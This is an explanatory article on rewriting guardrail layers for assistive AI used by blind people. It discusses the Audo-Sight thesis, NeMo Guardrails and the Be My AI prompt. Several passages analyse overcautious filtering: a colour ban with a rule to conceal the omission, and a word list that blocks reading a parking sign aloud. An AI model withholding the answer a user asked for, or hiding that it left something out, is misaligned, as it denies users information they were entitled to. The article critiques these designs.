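# Output-rewriting guardrail layers for accessibility and safety in assistive AI

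## What a rewriting layer does and where it sits

Assistive AI helps disabled people see, hear, read, speak, understand or get around. A blind person may point a phone at a letter to hear it read aloud. A deaf person may follow a meeting through automatic captions, and someone with little speech may use a communication aid that predicts the next word. Many of these systems now use a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to write answers piece by piece. Multimodal models also accept pictures or sound.

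In some assistive systems, a second component called the rewriting layer edits, filters or replaces the model's answer before it reaches the user. The model that writes the first answer is the base model. Rewriting layers are a type of guardrail. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) defines a guardrail as an algorithm that takes a model's input, its output or both, and determines whether and how to act on them to reduce risk. Most measurements of guardrails come from ordinary chatbots, and very few studies have tested a rewriting layer on an assistive system. Chatbot results can therefore suggest what would happen to a blind listener but cannot establish it.

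### From the camera to the ear

Suppose a blind woman holds a packet of painkillers in front of her phone and asks how many she should take. The phone takes a photograph, and a speech recogniser turns her question into text. The base model receives both and drafts an answer. The rewriting layer then checks the draft, changes it or leaves it alone, and passes the result to a speech synthesiser, so she hears only the final version. *Audo-Sight* (Bradshaw, Riahi Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes smart glasses that work roughly like this, though only some answers go through the rewriting layer and urgent ones skip it. In captioning, the speech recogniser acts as the base model and turns audio from a microphone into a transcript, which the layer edits before it appears on a screen.

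The layer is a function. Write q for the question, y for the draft and R for the set of rules. The delivered text z is then

z = L(q, y, R)

The layer needs the user's question as an input because a sentence that answers one question well may be useless as an answer to another. A detector in the layer checks whether the draft breaks a rule. If it does, a rewriter changes the draft to comply. If the layer can't produce an acceptable answer, the user gets a fallback, such as a refusal or a handover to a person.

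Each part can fail. A miss is an answer that breaks a rule and reaches the user unchanged, and a false alarm is an acceptable answer that the layer blocks or alters. A bypass is any way, deliberate or accidental, that a rule-breaking answer gets past the layer. A rewriter can also satisfy every rule and still do harm, for instance by changing "no more than eight" to "eight". Meaning preservation is the requirement that the new answer keep the original's meaning, including its numbers, negations and warnings.

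Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Aligner*, built a general-purpose corrector of this kind, a small model that receives the question and the draft and writes a corrected answer. If π is the base model and μ the corrector, the chance of delivering z is

P(z | q) = Σ μ(z | y, q) · π(y | q)

where the sum runs over every draft y that the base model might have written. The two factors are separate, which is why Ji and colleagues could put one trained corrector behind 11 different models without access to their internal weights. The formula also has a less welcome side. If the right fact appears neither in the question nor in the draft, the corrector has to supply it from its own memory. And R has vanished from the equation, because the rules are now implicit in the examples that trained μ; changing a rule means training again. *Stream Aligner* (2025) applies the same idea one sentence at a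 time, copying a sentence if it is correct and rewriting it if it is not.

### Five possible actions

Say the base model drafts this reply about the painkillers: "As you can see on the red label, the dose is two tablets every six hours. Do not take more than eight in a day." The layer can do five things with this draft.

| Action | What the woman hears |
|---|---|
| Pass | The draft, word for word. |
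| Delete | "The dose is two tablets every six hours. Do not take more than eight in a day." |
| Rewrite | "According to the label, the dose is two tablets every six hours, and no more than eight in a day." |
| Add a warning | The same answer, and then: "I read this from one photo and may have a number wrong. Please check with a pharmacist first." |
| Fall back | "I can't give you a dose from this photo. Shall I connect you to someone who can read the packet?" |

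Deletion is the simplest change, but here it removed the word "label" along with the offending phrase, so she can no longer tell whether the dose came from the packet or from the model's general knowledge. The rewrite keeps that information but lets a second program compose sentences about medicine. The warning leaves the content unchanged but makes the answer longer, and people would probably learn to ignore a warning on every answer. Falling back avoids giving her a wrong dose but gives her no dose at all, which is a real problem if nobody else is at home.

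A layer can combine these actions, and general systems already do. *Carolina Guide* (2026) describes an assistant for questions about academic policy that automatically corrects minor breaches in a draft and rejects drafts with major ones. AWS's *GENSEC02-BP01 Implement guardrails to mitigate harmful or incorrect model responses* suggests that a judging model could determine whether an answer gets a simple disclaimer or full human review.

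### The layer does not see the photograph

Suppose the packet actually gives the dose as one tablet. Passing, deleting and rewriting all deliver the wrong dose. A layer that works only on text can repair wording, but it cannot correct a misread photograph because it never receives the photograph. *Sckwoky at SHROOM-Visions* (2026) gives the example of "There are five apples and a banana", a well-formed sentence that is wrong only because the picture shows three apples. The problem may start with the picture itself, as *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025) lists low-quality images among the factors that often make captioning errors worse.

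Giving the layer the image would help, but finding visual mistakes is hard even with the picture. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a contest in which 27 teams tried to mark the exact characters in an answer that the image did not support. The best overlap with human annotators averaged 0.51 across four languages, where overlap is the number of characters that both the system and the annotators marked, divided by the number that either marked. This is a demanding measure, and the answers came from fairly small open models and from people who wrote errors on purpose, so the score does not give an error rate for any assistive product. Some teams entered detectors that used only the text. These can learn which kinds of phrase tend to be wrong, but they cannot check what is printed on a particular packet.

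A rewriting layer can occasionally catch an error from the text alone. Hanuschock and Silverman (2026), in *Innovation for Access*, a report of the American Foundation for the Blind, quote a person who asked an AI tool for the directions on a tube of topical medicine and got the reply "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day". A layer with the information that the medicine was a cream could catch the contradiction, as the person did. But if the reply had been to apply the cream four times a day instead of twice, a check on the wording would not have detected the error. The same problem affects captions. Another respondent's captions showed the wrong date for a citizenship ceremony, an error that can't be detected from the text alone.

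Dong and colleagues leave accuracy out of the requirements for a guardrail, arguing that it is a matter for the model, although they do include hallucination, the fluent invention of facts. This division is defensible for an ordinary chatbot, but harder to accept when the user has few ways of catching errors that both the model and the guardrail miss.

### When the user cannot check

A sighted person who doubts the dose an AI system gives can check the packet. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) reviews research showing that blind and low-vision people cannot independently confirm what an AI system tells them about an image, and that they sometimes overestimate its reliability. They do question its answers, though. *ADCanvas* (2026) studied a tool for blind and low-vision people who write audio descriptions of video. One participant was told that two cakes had come out of a microwave, and asked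 whether the microwave was visible at that point in the film. It was not. The tool gave false information in 4 of its 68 answers to visual questions. When the stakes are high, people often ask someone sighted, according to *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025).

Blind and low-vision people caught half of an app's errors on average in *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (Hong and Kacorri, 2024). The 12 participants used the app at home to name 15 grocery items and judged whether each name was right. They did not improve significantly when they repeated the task. The sample is small and the app was a simple object recogniser, so the figure may not apply to a conversational model. However, errors stated in full sentences are unlikely to be easier to notice. The American Foundation for the Blind's survey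 also suggests that users miss harmful errors, as 21% of blind and low-vision users of AI descriptions reported harm from an error, compared with 9% of sighted users.

Listeners can't rely on tone to judge whether an answer is correct, either. Anders Søgaard, a researcher interviewed in sciencenews.dk's *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it*, finds that the hardest questions tend to get the most confident answers. A rewriter that cuts "probably" and "it looks like" to save time could therefore remove one of the few remaining cues that an answer may be wrong. *Beyond Alternative Text* (2026) argues for judging helpfulness, correctness and ease of checking separately. This distinction is useful for rewriting because smoother wording can make an answer more helpful but harder to check, as happened above when "label" was removed.

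### Two families of rule

The set R usually contains accessibility rules and safety rules. Accessibility rules make the answer easier for the person to use. They remove phrases such as "as you can see", replace vague pointing with a location, and keep spoken answers short because a listener cannot skim. Safety rules reduce the risk that the answer hurts someone, for example by preserving doses and warnings or by blocking abuse and dangerous instructions.

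The two families of rules usually agree, but they can conflict over something like a cold remedy that comes in two strips, one for the day and one for the night. The woman asks which is which, and the base model drafts, "The yellow strip is for the day and the blue one is for the night." An accessibility rule against mentioning colour, like the one *Audo-Sight* (Ainary, 2025) gave to a response editor for blind users, would remove both adjectives, leaving only the statement that one strip is for the day and the other for the night. A safety rule that protects whatever distinguishes two medicines would keep the colours, and a low-vision user may well be able to see them.

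The rewriting layer cannot supply the better wording, "the strip on the left", because the draft does not mention left or right and the layer does not receive the photograph. It can leave the colours in or ask the base model for positions. If it follows the instruction to give a location without that information, it will make one up.

### Training, prompts and input filters

Developers can also shape answers before there is a draft to edit. Among these methods, training changes the model most deeply, and only training can make the base model better at reading a blurred label. But trained behavior is slow to change. Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues (2023) point out in *NeMo Guardrails* that users cannot easily alter trained-in rules once the model is running, and that each rule requires a large set of human-rated responses. A small company that rents its base model may be unable to retrain it.

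A system prompt is an instruction that the developer places before every question. It costs almost nothing and takes a minute to edit. It also acts while the model still has the photograph, so a prompt that asks for positions instead of colours could have prevented the problem with the two strips. However, nothing checks whether the model complied.

An input filter checks the question before the base model answers. It can stop an abusive request without generating a reply, but it can miss a harmless question whose answer could be dangerous, such as "How many of these do I take?" Strict filters also often refuse legitimate questions that contain a trigger word, as *Carolina Guide* notes, and its designers added suggested rephrasings to help users whose questions are refused. To reduce needless refusals, *Safe responses matter* (2026) proposes judging the generated output instead. Its classifiers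 work on the base model's internal states and vote on whether to release the text. This method requires access to those internal states, and it can only release or withhold the text, not rewrite it.

The rewriting layer has the advantage of working on the model's actual output. It can sit behind almost any model, and where the rules are written out, a developer can change them without touching that model. But it adds delay and makes errors of its own. Combining controls seems to work better than relying on one. When Rebedea and colleagues tested input and output checks together on gpt-3.5-turbo, the share of harmful requests blocked rose from 93% to nearly 99%, while the checks stopped about 2% of helpful ones. The test used chat requests and the system only blocked them, so the result doesn't show how well rewriting works. Rebedea and colleagues also advise against using their toolkit on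 its own where that can be avoided, especially for safety.

### Where the toolkits came from and what they offer now

Much of the tooling dates from 2023, when researchers at NVIDIA published NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit that sits between the user and the model. Developers write their rules in Colang, a small language for describing how a conversation may proceed, and add their own checks in Python. Guardrails AI, a separate project, began by checking the format and quality of output. The version that Dong and colleagues reviewed in 2024 handled only text. Developers specified what a valid answer looked like, and when an answer failed a check, the tool sent the model a corrective prompt asking it to try again.

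NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* now lists NeMo Guardrails checks on the input, the conversation, retrieved documents, the use of external tools and the output. Output checks may filter, edit or block an answer before delivery. NVIDIA's *Rail Outcomes* reduces every decision to allow, block or transform. A blocked answer comes with no message for the user, so the developer of an assistive app has to write the fallback. Version 0.24.1, the current one in NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, can also check a finished answer without generating a new one, and it withholds streamed text if the check crashes. Companies can also get the toolkit inside a commercial platform, as Red Hat's *Chapter 1. Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* describes.

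Guardrails AI's *Error and Remediation* lists seven responses to a failed check: log it and do nothing, raise an error, ask the model again, fix the text, filter out the faulty field, return nothing, or fix the text and ask again if the fix fails. Guardrails AI's *validator on fail actions* gives an example in which the automatic fix changes "damn you!" to "you!", removing the swearing but leaving text that means nothing. Neither Guardrails AI nor NVIDIA's toolkit includes a warning among its standard actions, although a developer could add one through NVIDIA's transform or a custom action in Guardrails AI.

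Rewriting is harder to add to a voice assistant, which feels quick when it starts talking before the model has finished writing and therefore needs streamed text. NVIDIA does not apply transforms to streamed output, and Guardrails AI supports only logging and raising an error with streaming. A developer who wants both rewriting and early speech has to buffer the text in chunks and build the checks for those chunks separately.

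## A complete example, the 2025 Audo-Sight response editor

For a 2025 master's thesis at the University of North Texas, Ainary built a rewriting layer into Audo-Sight, software for smart glasses. The layer runs on NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails toolkit and is meant to make answers "blind-friendly" before a speech synthesiser reads them out. The thesis prints many of the layer's rules, so readers can work out how the layer would probably treat a particular answer.

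### Nine seconds from question to answer

The prototype is a custom glasses frame with a small camera in place of one lens, connected to a laptop. To ask a question, the user holds down the laptop's space bar and speaks. The system keeps the image from the moment the key is pressed, on the assumption that the question is about that image. The speech recogniser is OpenAI's Whisper, and the base model is Llama 3.2 11B Vision Instruct, which runs on Hive AI's servers.

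The spoken answer began an average of 8.85 seconds after the question ended. The base model took 5.62 seconds of that, speech recognition took 1.65 seconds for a two-second recording, and the rewriting layer took 1.34 seconds, or about 15% of the wait. The base model's time varied from roughly five to eight seconds, a larger difference than the time the layer added. Ainary does not report how many questions these averages cover, or whether the layer took longer on long answers.

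### Three files

A NeMo Guardrails configuration is a folder of files, and NVIDIA's *Configuration Guide* describes what usually goes in each. Ainary's layer follows the standard layout, with one file for general settings and instructions, one for Python functions and one for flow rules.

The first file, config.yml, names the provider of the language model that does the rewriting. It also contains sample answers, which set the tone, and general instructions in plain English. Among the instructions that Ainary prints are these:

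- Do not discuss "the blind or any other sensitive information".
- Do not say what colour a person, an object or an image is, and remove sentences about background colours.
- Do not talk about the visual appearance or attractiveness of a person or thing.
- Mention important information "like values" if it is present in the question.
- "Do not mention that you did not consider the colors."

NVIDIA compares general instructions to a system prompt, so these rules are only instructions to a second language model, which may not follow them. The thesis does not name that model, which makes the layer hard to reproduce. One model may apply a colour ban to every sentence, while another may make sensible exceptions.

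The first instruction is presumably meant to prevent patronising remarks, but it is a strange rule for this audience. If a museum visitor asks what a poster says and it advertises a touch tour for blind visitors, a rewriter that follows the rule literally would have to omit who the tour is for, which is the detail that matters most to her.

The second file, actions.py, holds Python functions, including one that looks for offensive terms. Ainary lists 27 of these terms. Some are insults, such as "blind as a bat". Others express pity ("poor thing"), discourage the user ("you won't be able to do this") or assume that the user can see ("use your eyes!"). A word list at least gives the same result for the same answer every time, whereas a language model may not.

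The third file, rails.co, contains the flow rules, which determine when each function runs and what happens next. A function that no flow calls does nothing. With no rules configured, the toolkit essentially forwards requests to the model, as Rebedea and colleagues note in its documentation. Ainary describes this file in two sentences and does not print the flows. According to the thesis, the offensive terms "can be filtered or blocked", but these outcomes are very different for the listener, and readers cannot tell which one she would get without seeing the flows.

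### Edits that need the photograph

Ainary gives three examples of what the layer should do to a draft.

| Draft | Intended answer | What the draft does not contain |
|---|---|---|
| "it's over there" | "The laptop is placed on the table, directly in front of you." | The table and the direction |
| "a door" | "a wooden door with a brass handle" | The materials and the handle |
| "Pick up the red box in front of you" | "Pick up the box that is next to your laptop" | The laptop |

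The intended answers are clearly better for a blind listener, at least in the first two cases. But all three contain facts missing from the draft, and this layer does not receive the photograph either. If the full draft mentions the laptop in another sentence, the rewriter can move that detail to where it is useful. Otherwise it has to invent the detail, and inventing "directly in front of you" is dangerous for someone about to reach for a hot drink.

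The third edit also removes "in front of you" along with the colour, even though a blind person can use that direction. The second edit is hard to reconcile with the instruction not to describe visual appearance, unless the rewriter classifies wood and brass as tactile details.

Audo-Sight also adjusts the prompt before the base model answers, which is a better time to ask for positions. However, when the base model is responding too slowly, an object detector turns the picture into text, and a text-only model answers from that. The draft may then be little more than a list of objects, which leaves the rewriter with even less information.

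### Asking about the colour of a shirt

In the introduction to the thesis, Ainary advises against mentioning colour "unless it serves a functional purpose", and accepts that colour sometimes distinguishes objects. The printed configuration bans colour without this exception and instructs the model not to mention that it has left colour out.

Blind people do ask about colour. *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (2018) collects questions they asked about their own photographs, including "What color socks are these?" Ainary chose data from this collection to evaluate Audo-Sight, so the test material probably included colour questions that the rules forbid the system to answer. In *Vision Skills Needed to Answer Visual Questions*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2020) analysed over 27,000 questions about images and treated colour recognition as one of four basic skills, alongside recognising objects, reading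 text and counting.

Suppose a blind man has laid two shirts on his bed and asks, "Which shirt is blue?" The base model drafts, "The shirt on the left is blue and the one on the right is white." A crude rewriter would strip out the colours, leaving something like "There is a shirt on the left and another on the right," which follows the rules but doesn't answer his question. Since the question already contains the word "blue", a better rewriter would reply, "The one on the left," which follows the rules and answers him. The instruction to mention important information from the question may even allow the rewriter to say "blue". So the colour ban does not necessarily ruin this answer, but the result depends on how well an unnamed model interprets conflicting instructions.

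If he holds up one shirt and asks, "What colour is this?", there is no such workaround. The draft is "It's blue", and the rules forbid "blue", the only useful word in it. The rewriter could describe the collar and sleeves instead. Saying "I can't tell you the colour" would at least let him ask someone else, but another rule tells the model not to mention that it cannot specify colours. If he hears only about the collar and sleeves, he won't know whether the light was poor, the system misunderstood him or a rule removed the answer. He will probably ask again, and the same rule will apply.

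The ban on mentioning the omission does more harm here than the ban on colour, because a user who knows that the system leaves out colours can work around it. Silence is reasonable when colour is irrelevant, since users would not want to hear "I have left out the colours" after every answer, but it is not justified when the user has asked about colour.

### Reading a sign aloud

The word list causes a different kind of error. A blind passenger asks what the sign beside the car says. The base model correctly answers, "The sign says 'Handicapped parking, permit required,'" but "handicapped" is on Ainary's list.

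The thesis does not show how the function matches terms or what it does after a match. NVIDIA's *Output Rails*, a guide to checking a model's answers, includes an example blocked-word function that a developer could easily copy. It converts the answer to lower case, searches for each term anywhere in the text and replaces the whole answer with a fixed refusal if it finds one. With that design, the passenger would hear a refusal and learn nothing about the sign. If the function removed only the blocked word, she would hear "parking, permit required", which could describe a residents' bay. Her driver might then park there without the right permit, or drive on even though she has a disabled person's permit.

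The best action is to pass the answer unchanged, because she asked what the sign said. Changing "handicapped" to "accessible" would preserve the meaning but not the exact words. Many people find the word offensive when someone applies it to them, but here the system is only reporting the words printed on a sign.

Other entries on the list would cause similar false alarms if the function searched for terms anywhere in the text. "Retard" is part of "fire-retardant", a common word on furniture labels. "Open your eyes" could easily appear in the instructions for eye drops, which some people with eye disease use every day. A simple search would also miss "Look at that sign", because the list's entry, "look at that!", includes an exclamation mark. The printed terms and instructions also omit "as you can see", which Ainary names as a phrase to avoid, though the full configuration may cover it.

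Replacing the list with a language model would not automatically solve the problem. In another example from NVIDIA, a user reports that a company slogan contains the misspelling "ixiot" and asks for the right word. The base model answers "idiot", and a second model blocks the answer because the policy forbids any word that someone could consider offensive. NVIDIA presents this as the check working as intended, which is true under that policy. But a blind person who wants to know what is written on a wall needs a policy that lets the model read offensive words to her while still preventing it from insulting her.

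### The public version and its age check

Ainary also designed a version for shared use in places such as museums and shopping centres. The private version recognises its registered user by voice, while the public version uses a neural network to estimate whether the speaker is under 18 from patterns in the pitch and tone of their voice. If the system cannot tell, it may ask whether the speaker is an adult, but a child can falsely answer yes.

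Audo-Sight pairs questions from adults with a picture without filtering them first. Questions from children first pass through an input filter, Llama Guard 3-1B, a small safety model made by Meta. According to Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-1B*, the model labels text safe or unsafe and lists which of 13 hazard categories, such as violent crimes, any unsafe text falls into. Audo-Sight blocks unsafe questions and gives the child a message instead of an answer.

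The Llama Guard filter does not do everything Ainary wants from it. In the thesis's example, a child who asks about an ancient war gets a simple, factual account, while an adult gets the tactics and the casualties. Llama Guard can label the question, but it cannot simplify the answer. The rest of the public version works like the private one, and none of the printed rules for the rewriting layer mention age. If a child asks "What is happening in this painting?" about a painting of a beheading, the filter would let the question through because the question itself is harmless. Llama Guard can also classify answers, so running it again on the draft could catch some of these cases, but it would only block the description when the child needs a gentler one.

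A child whom the system takes for an adult bypasses the filter completely, and an adult with a young-sounding voice may lose access to legitimate answers. Ainary reports no error rate for the age estimate or the filter. NVIDIA's results for Llama Guard 4, a later model in the same family, give a rough idea of how such filters perform. Across four kinds of test, it caught 41% to 69% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 3% to 11% of safe ones. Audo-Sight filters questions rather than answers, so its rates in a museum could be quite different.

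### What the evaluation counted

Ainary compared Audo-Sight's answers with and without the rewriting layer and looked for three kinds of bad answer:

- inaccessible directions, such as "Take the blue box";
- praise of visual beauty in a way that evokes pity;
- vague answers, such as "It is over there".

Ainary concludes that the layer produced an "overwhelming reduction" in every category, but does not say how many answers the comparison included or who judged them. The results appear only in a bar chart, with no percentages in the text. A drop from 8 bad answers in 10 to 2 would look the same on such a chart as a drop from 800 in 1,000 to 200, but would be much weaker evidence. Ainary also describes the bad answers as "intentionally produced", which may mean someone provoked the base model into giving them. If so, the chart would exaggerate how often the model gives such answers in ordinary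 use.

The layer plausibly reduced these faults, since a language model told to remove colours will usually do so. But the three categories closely match the faults that the rules target, so the evaluation mostly shows whether the layer followed its instructions, not whether people still got the information they asked for. The category of vague answers could even reward errors, because replacing "over there" with an invented position removes a vague answer and adds a false one. The evaluation also has no category for offensive language, so it does not test the word list.

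*How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026) uses a scoring method that would have revealed some of this loss. For two weeks, 20 blind and low-vision people used an app to ask about their surroundings, and the researchers judged whether each answerable question got a correct answer. They had separate categories for answers that were true but incomplete, such as naming only some of a shirt's colours, and for answers that ignored the question. They also distinguished ignoring a question from abstaining, where the app said it could not help.

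The two methods would give almost opposite results in the shirt example. The table applies both to possible answers to "What colour is this?" when the shirt is blue.

| Answer | Would Ainary's categories count a fault? | Category in the diary study |
|---|---|---|
| "It's blue." | Probably, because it mentions a colour | Correct |
| "It has long sleeves and a collar." | No | Ignored |
| "I can't tell you the colour." | Probably not | Abstained |

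Ainary could have measured the loss without running the system again, because the comparison already included answers from before and after rewriting. A second judge could have counted how many questions each set answered. Removing 50 colour words would be a success if every question were still answered, but if ten of those words were the answers, users would have good reason to switch the layer off.

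The thesis leaves studies with blind users to future work. Bradshaw and colleagues later tested a redesigned Audo-Sight with eight legally blind people. The redesign uses the editor on only one of its four routes. Participants' feedback included preferences about when the system should describe colours.

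## Writing the accessibility rules

Audo-Sight's ban on colour words was easy to write, but it would remove the answer to a question about colour. A rule also needs to state when it applies, which developers can work out from what disabled people report about the answers they already get.

A University of Maryland study is a good source of such reports. Mirchandani (2026) summarises its main complaint in *AI can describe a picture*, an October news story, as being that Be My AI often gives blind users long answers instead of the particular detail they need. Be My AI is a feature of the Be My Eyes app that describes a user's photograph and answers follow-up questions about it. In the study's paper, *Say It My Way*, Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked 11 blind people to use the app for five tasks in a laboratory and then for ten days in their own lives.

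In daily use, participants entered a median of 10 words per interaction and got a median of 160 back. Most interactions still succeeded, so the main drawback was the time they took. The app did not accept a question with the first photograph, so a woman looking for her keys had to sit through a general description before she could ask about them.

### From a complaint to a rule

Participants also disliked how Be My AI described positions. It used phrases such as "top left of the image", which are little help to someone who cannot see the image. Some people wanted directions relative to their hand, while others preferred directions relative to a familiar object such as a laptop.

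"Tell me where to reach" is a clear need, but a machine requires more detail. A developer could write the rule in four parts:

- **Condition:** the draft gives a position relative to the image, photo or frame.
- **Action:** replace it with a position relative to the user's hand or a familiar object, if the draft contains one.
- **Exception:** leave it alone if the user asked about the picture itself, for example how to centre a photograph.
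- **Otherwise:** ask the base model for a usable position, and never guess one from the wording.

The final part is necessary because "top left" in a picture doesn't always correspond to the same physical direction. The top of the picture is higher up when the phone points at a shelf, but usually farther away when it points down at a table. A rewriter that receives only text has no data on which way the phone was pointing.

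Once people can choose settings, the rules are no longer the same for everyone. If s is the person's settings and t is the task, the earlier formula for the delivered answer becomes

z = L(q, y, R(s, t))

The layer usually has to infer t from the question q. Be My AI gives its first description without a question, so the layer would have to rely on the settings alone.

The rules in R fall into three kinds. Format rules cover symbols and layout, and plain code can enforce them. Wording rules cover how sentences are phrased, and checking them usually requires a language model. Content rules determine what the answer includes, and they depend on the person and the task.

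### Format rules

A speech synthesiser may read aloud the symbols that Markdown uses for headings, bold text and lists, and the commands that LaTeX uses for mathematics. Code can remove this markup quickly, but careless removal can change the meaning. For example, LaTeX writes one half as `\frac{1}{2}`. If the code deletes the command and the braces, "12" remains, and half a tablet becomes 12 tablets. The code has to translate the fraction into "one half".

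Markdown also uses underscores for italics, but many email addresses contain underscores. A cleaner that deletes every underscore would give the listener an address that does not work. A safer rule removes only matching pairs around a word and skips addresses, passwords and product codes.

Rules for numbers need similar care. Code can turn "5 mg" into "5 milligrams" and "1–2 min" into "1 to 2 minutes", but the dash in a phone number does not mean "to", and "03/04" on a yoghurt pot could mean 3 April or 4 March. If the meaning is unclear, the code should leave the text as printed. Many speech synthesisers also expand numbers, so the developer should listen to the voice the product will use before adding rules.

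A simpler rule is to put each list item on its own line. Screen-reader users can then move through the list one item at a time, and many synthetic voices pause between lines.

Format code should run last. A language model that has just corrected the wording may have put the markdown back in.

### Wording rules

A phrase list can catch "as you can see", but it takes a language model to recognise that "press the one that stands out" relies on sight.

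The rule should forbid a visual cue only when it is the only way to identify something. "Press the green button on the left" would pass because a blind listener can use "on the left". "Press the green button" would go back to the base model for a position. A rule against all visual cues would remove "green" from the first sentence for no benefit, and a low-vision listener may be able to use that cue.

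Sending the draft back to the base model makes sense because that model has the photograph. Two participants in the Maryland study found ways to use the model's access to the photograph. One told the app that she was blind and could not see what was in the frame, and it began to describe the objects around the one she wanted. The other said that her next photograph would show her hand touching a bottle, and asked whether to move left, right, up or down.

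The best place for a rule about directions is therefore the system prompt, with a detector in the rewriting layer to check that the model complied. In interviews for *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (Kodandaram, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), blind computer users described AI guidance that was too long or fragmented, and suggestions that did not follow their prompts.

### Content rules

Some rules depend on the person, such as how precisely to describe colour. One man in the Maryland study, who had lost his sight later in life, wanted to know the exact shade of his clothes because there are dozens of blues. Another participant, a woman blind from birth, was happy with broad categories such as black and red. This difference fits earlier research linking preferences to a person's history of vision. Two people are too few to base a default on, but a developer can ask users what they want.

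The right length for a description can change from hour to hour for the same person. In the unfamiliar laboratory, participants wanted detailed descriptions to build a mental map of the room. When they were looking for something in a hurry, they wanted only what would help them find it. A woman searching for her TV remote would have liked the app to tell her that the remote was not in the picture, so she could take the next photograph sooner. A man getting ready to go out suggested a "hurry button" for times when an answer as short as "no stain" would be enough.

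A short answer can leave out something important. One participant asked whether there were cups of liquid near a packet of soup, because she didn't want to knock one over. A rule for short answers should therefore cut decoration first and keep any mention of things the user might spill, hit or trip over. The response could give the direct answer first, then hazards near the object the user asked about, then everything else if the user wants it.

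Participants were not in a hurry in about 85% of the interactions with the app that they recorded in daily life, so the evidence for a hurry setting comes mainly from interviews. They tried to customise answers in 46% of interactions when hurried, compared with 54% when not. The difference is small, but it makes sense that people short of time don't want to type instructions. A button or saved setting would suit them better, but Be My AI did not save preferences between conversations.

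### The Be My AI prompt, line by line

Few makers of assistive AI publish their rules. *Guiding Multimodal Large Language Models* (Gonzalez Penuela, Arias-Russi and Capriles, 2025) includes a system prompt for Be My AI that gives June 2024 as the model's knowledge cutoff. Be My Eyes may have changed the prompt since. The table paraphrases the prompt's lines and shows which could move into a rewriting layer.

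| Line in the prompt | Kind of rule | Could it move into the layer? |
|---|---|---|
| Use no markdown or LaTeX | Format | Yes, as plain code |
| Put each list item on a new line | Format | Yes, if the draft shows where each item starts |
| Give messages no titles and do not quote replies | Mostly format | Yes, though an unmarked title may need a language model |
| Do not introduce yourself | Wording | Yes, by deleting the introduction |
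| Start the first description with a noun phrase, if natural | Wording | Yes, with a language model |
| You cannot help physically | Wording | Partly, as a check for offers of physical help |
| You may describe adult content | Content | No, but the layer must not block these descriptions |
| Transcribe text word for word on request | Content | No, because this needs the photograph |
| Ask for details or a new picture if necessary | Content | Only as a fallback |
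| Suggest calling a volunteer when unsure | Content | Partly, if the layer receives a signal of doubt |

The app's name and the statement that it is assisting a blind person can stay in the prompt, since they provide background for the base model.

The noun-phrase rule suits a rewriter well. The rewriter shortens "The image shows a mug on a desk" to "A mug on a desk", which spares the listener three words and loses no information. The layer only has to check whether the description is the first in the conversation.

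Word-for-word transcription is harder because almost every other accessibility rule conflicts with it. A plain-language rule would simplify a letter, and a format rule might alter a reference number. To prevent this, the base model could return transcribed text in a separate field that the rewriter may not edit. After hearing the letter, the person can ask for an explanation.

The instruction to suggest calling a volunteer when unsure depends on the model's ability to detect its own uncertainty. A text-only layer can spot "this might be" in a draft, but it can't detect uncertainty when the draft states a mistake confidently. It is better to leave this instruction in the prompt and have the layer check that the rewriter has kept any suggestion to call a volunteer.

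The prompt contains no rules about length, colour or directions. Rules on length and directions would be sensible additions, because Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues' participants complained about long descriptions and about being given positions within the image. However, the version of the app they used may have had a different prompt.

### Predicting the question

Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues also tested whether other people's questions could help a model predict what a user wants to know. They used VizWiz-LF, which contains 600 pairs of questions and photographs from VizWiz, the collection Ainary also drew on. After removing poor entries, they kept 491 pairs as a library and 92 for testing.

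For each test photograph, their software found the four most similar photographs in the library. It then gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, the base model, the test photograph and the questions people had asked about those four. In the comparison condition, the model received the test photograph without any past questions. The model did not receive the user's real question in either condition.

The researchers counted a description as accurate if it answered that hidden question. With past questions, 70 of the 92 descriptions did (76.1%), compared with 58 (63.0%) without them. Both descriptions answered the question for 57 photographs, and neither did for 21. Of the remaining 14, only the description written with past questions answered it for 13, one fewer than the paper reports, and only the description written without them did for one. A 13-to-1 split is unlikely to be due to chance.

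The researchers evaluated the answers themselves, and no blind users took part. They also point out that the model had probably seen the photographs during training. Past questions could not fix misreadings. For a thermostat set to 75 degrees, one description gave 77 and the other 73.

Both conditions in the experiment used the same adapted version of the Be My AI prompt, without the app's name or the volunteer line. The improvement therefore came from the past questions, and the experiment does not test the prompt's rules. But the result supports a content rule to answer the likely question first. In one case, the user wanted to know how much sodium a product contained. The description made with past questions said that no nutritional information was visible, so the user would know to turn the packet round.

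This rule also belongs in the base model's prompt, since the base model can look for the nutrition label.

### Pictures, videos and charts

Evidence from outside Be My AI also shows that one description cannot suit everyone. *Investigating Use Cases of AI-Powered Scene Description Applications* (2024) describes interviews with 28 blind and low-vision screen reader users, who wanted different details in image descriptions on news sites, shopping sites and blogs.

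*Context-Aware Image Descriptions for Web Accessibility* (Gubbi Mohanbabu and Pavel, 2024) presents a browser extension that gives the model the surrounding page's text as well as the image. On a furniture shop's page, the description generated from the image alone covered the whole room and said the sofa had velvet-like fabric. The description that also used the page text focused on the sofa and called the fabric chenille. Twelve blind and low-vision participants rated the descriptions with page context higher for quality, relevance, plausibility and how easily they could imagine the image.

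A text-only rewriting layer could use page text, although this system generated new descriptions rather than rewriting existing ones. Participants recognised the risk that specific details make people trust a description too much. For example, "chenille" sounds as if the model identified the fabric from the image, when it may have copied the word from the seller. A wording rule could make the source clear with a phrase such as "the shop describes the fabric as chenille".

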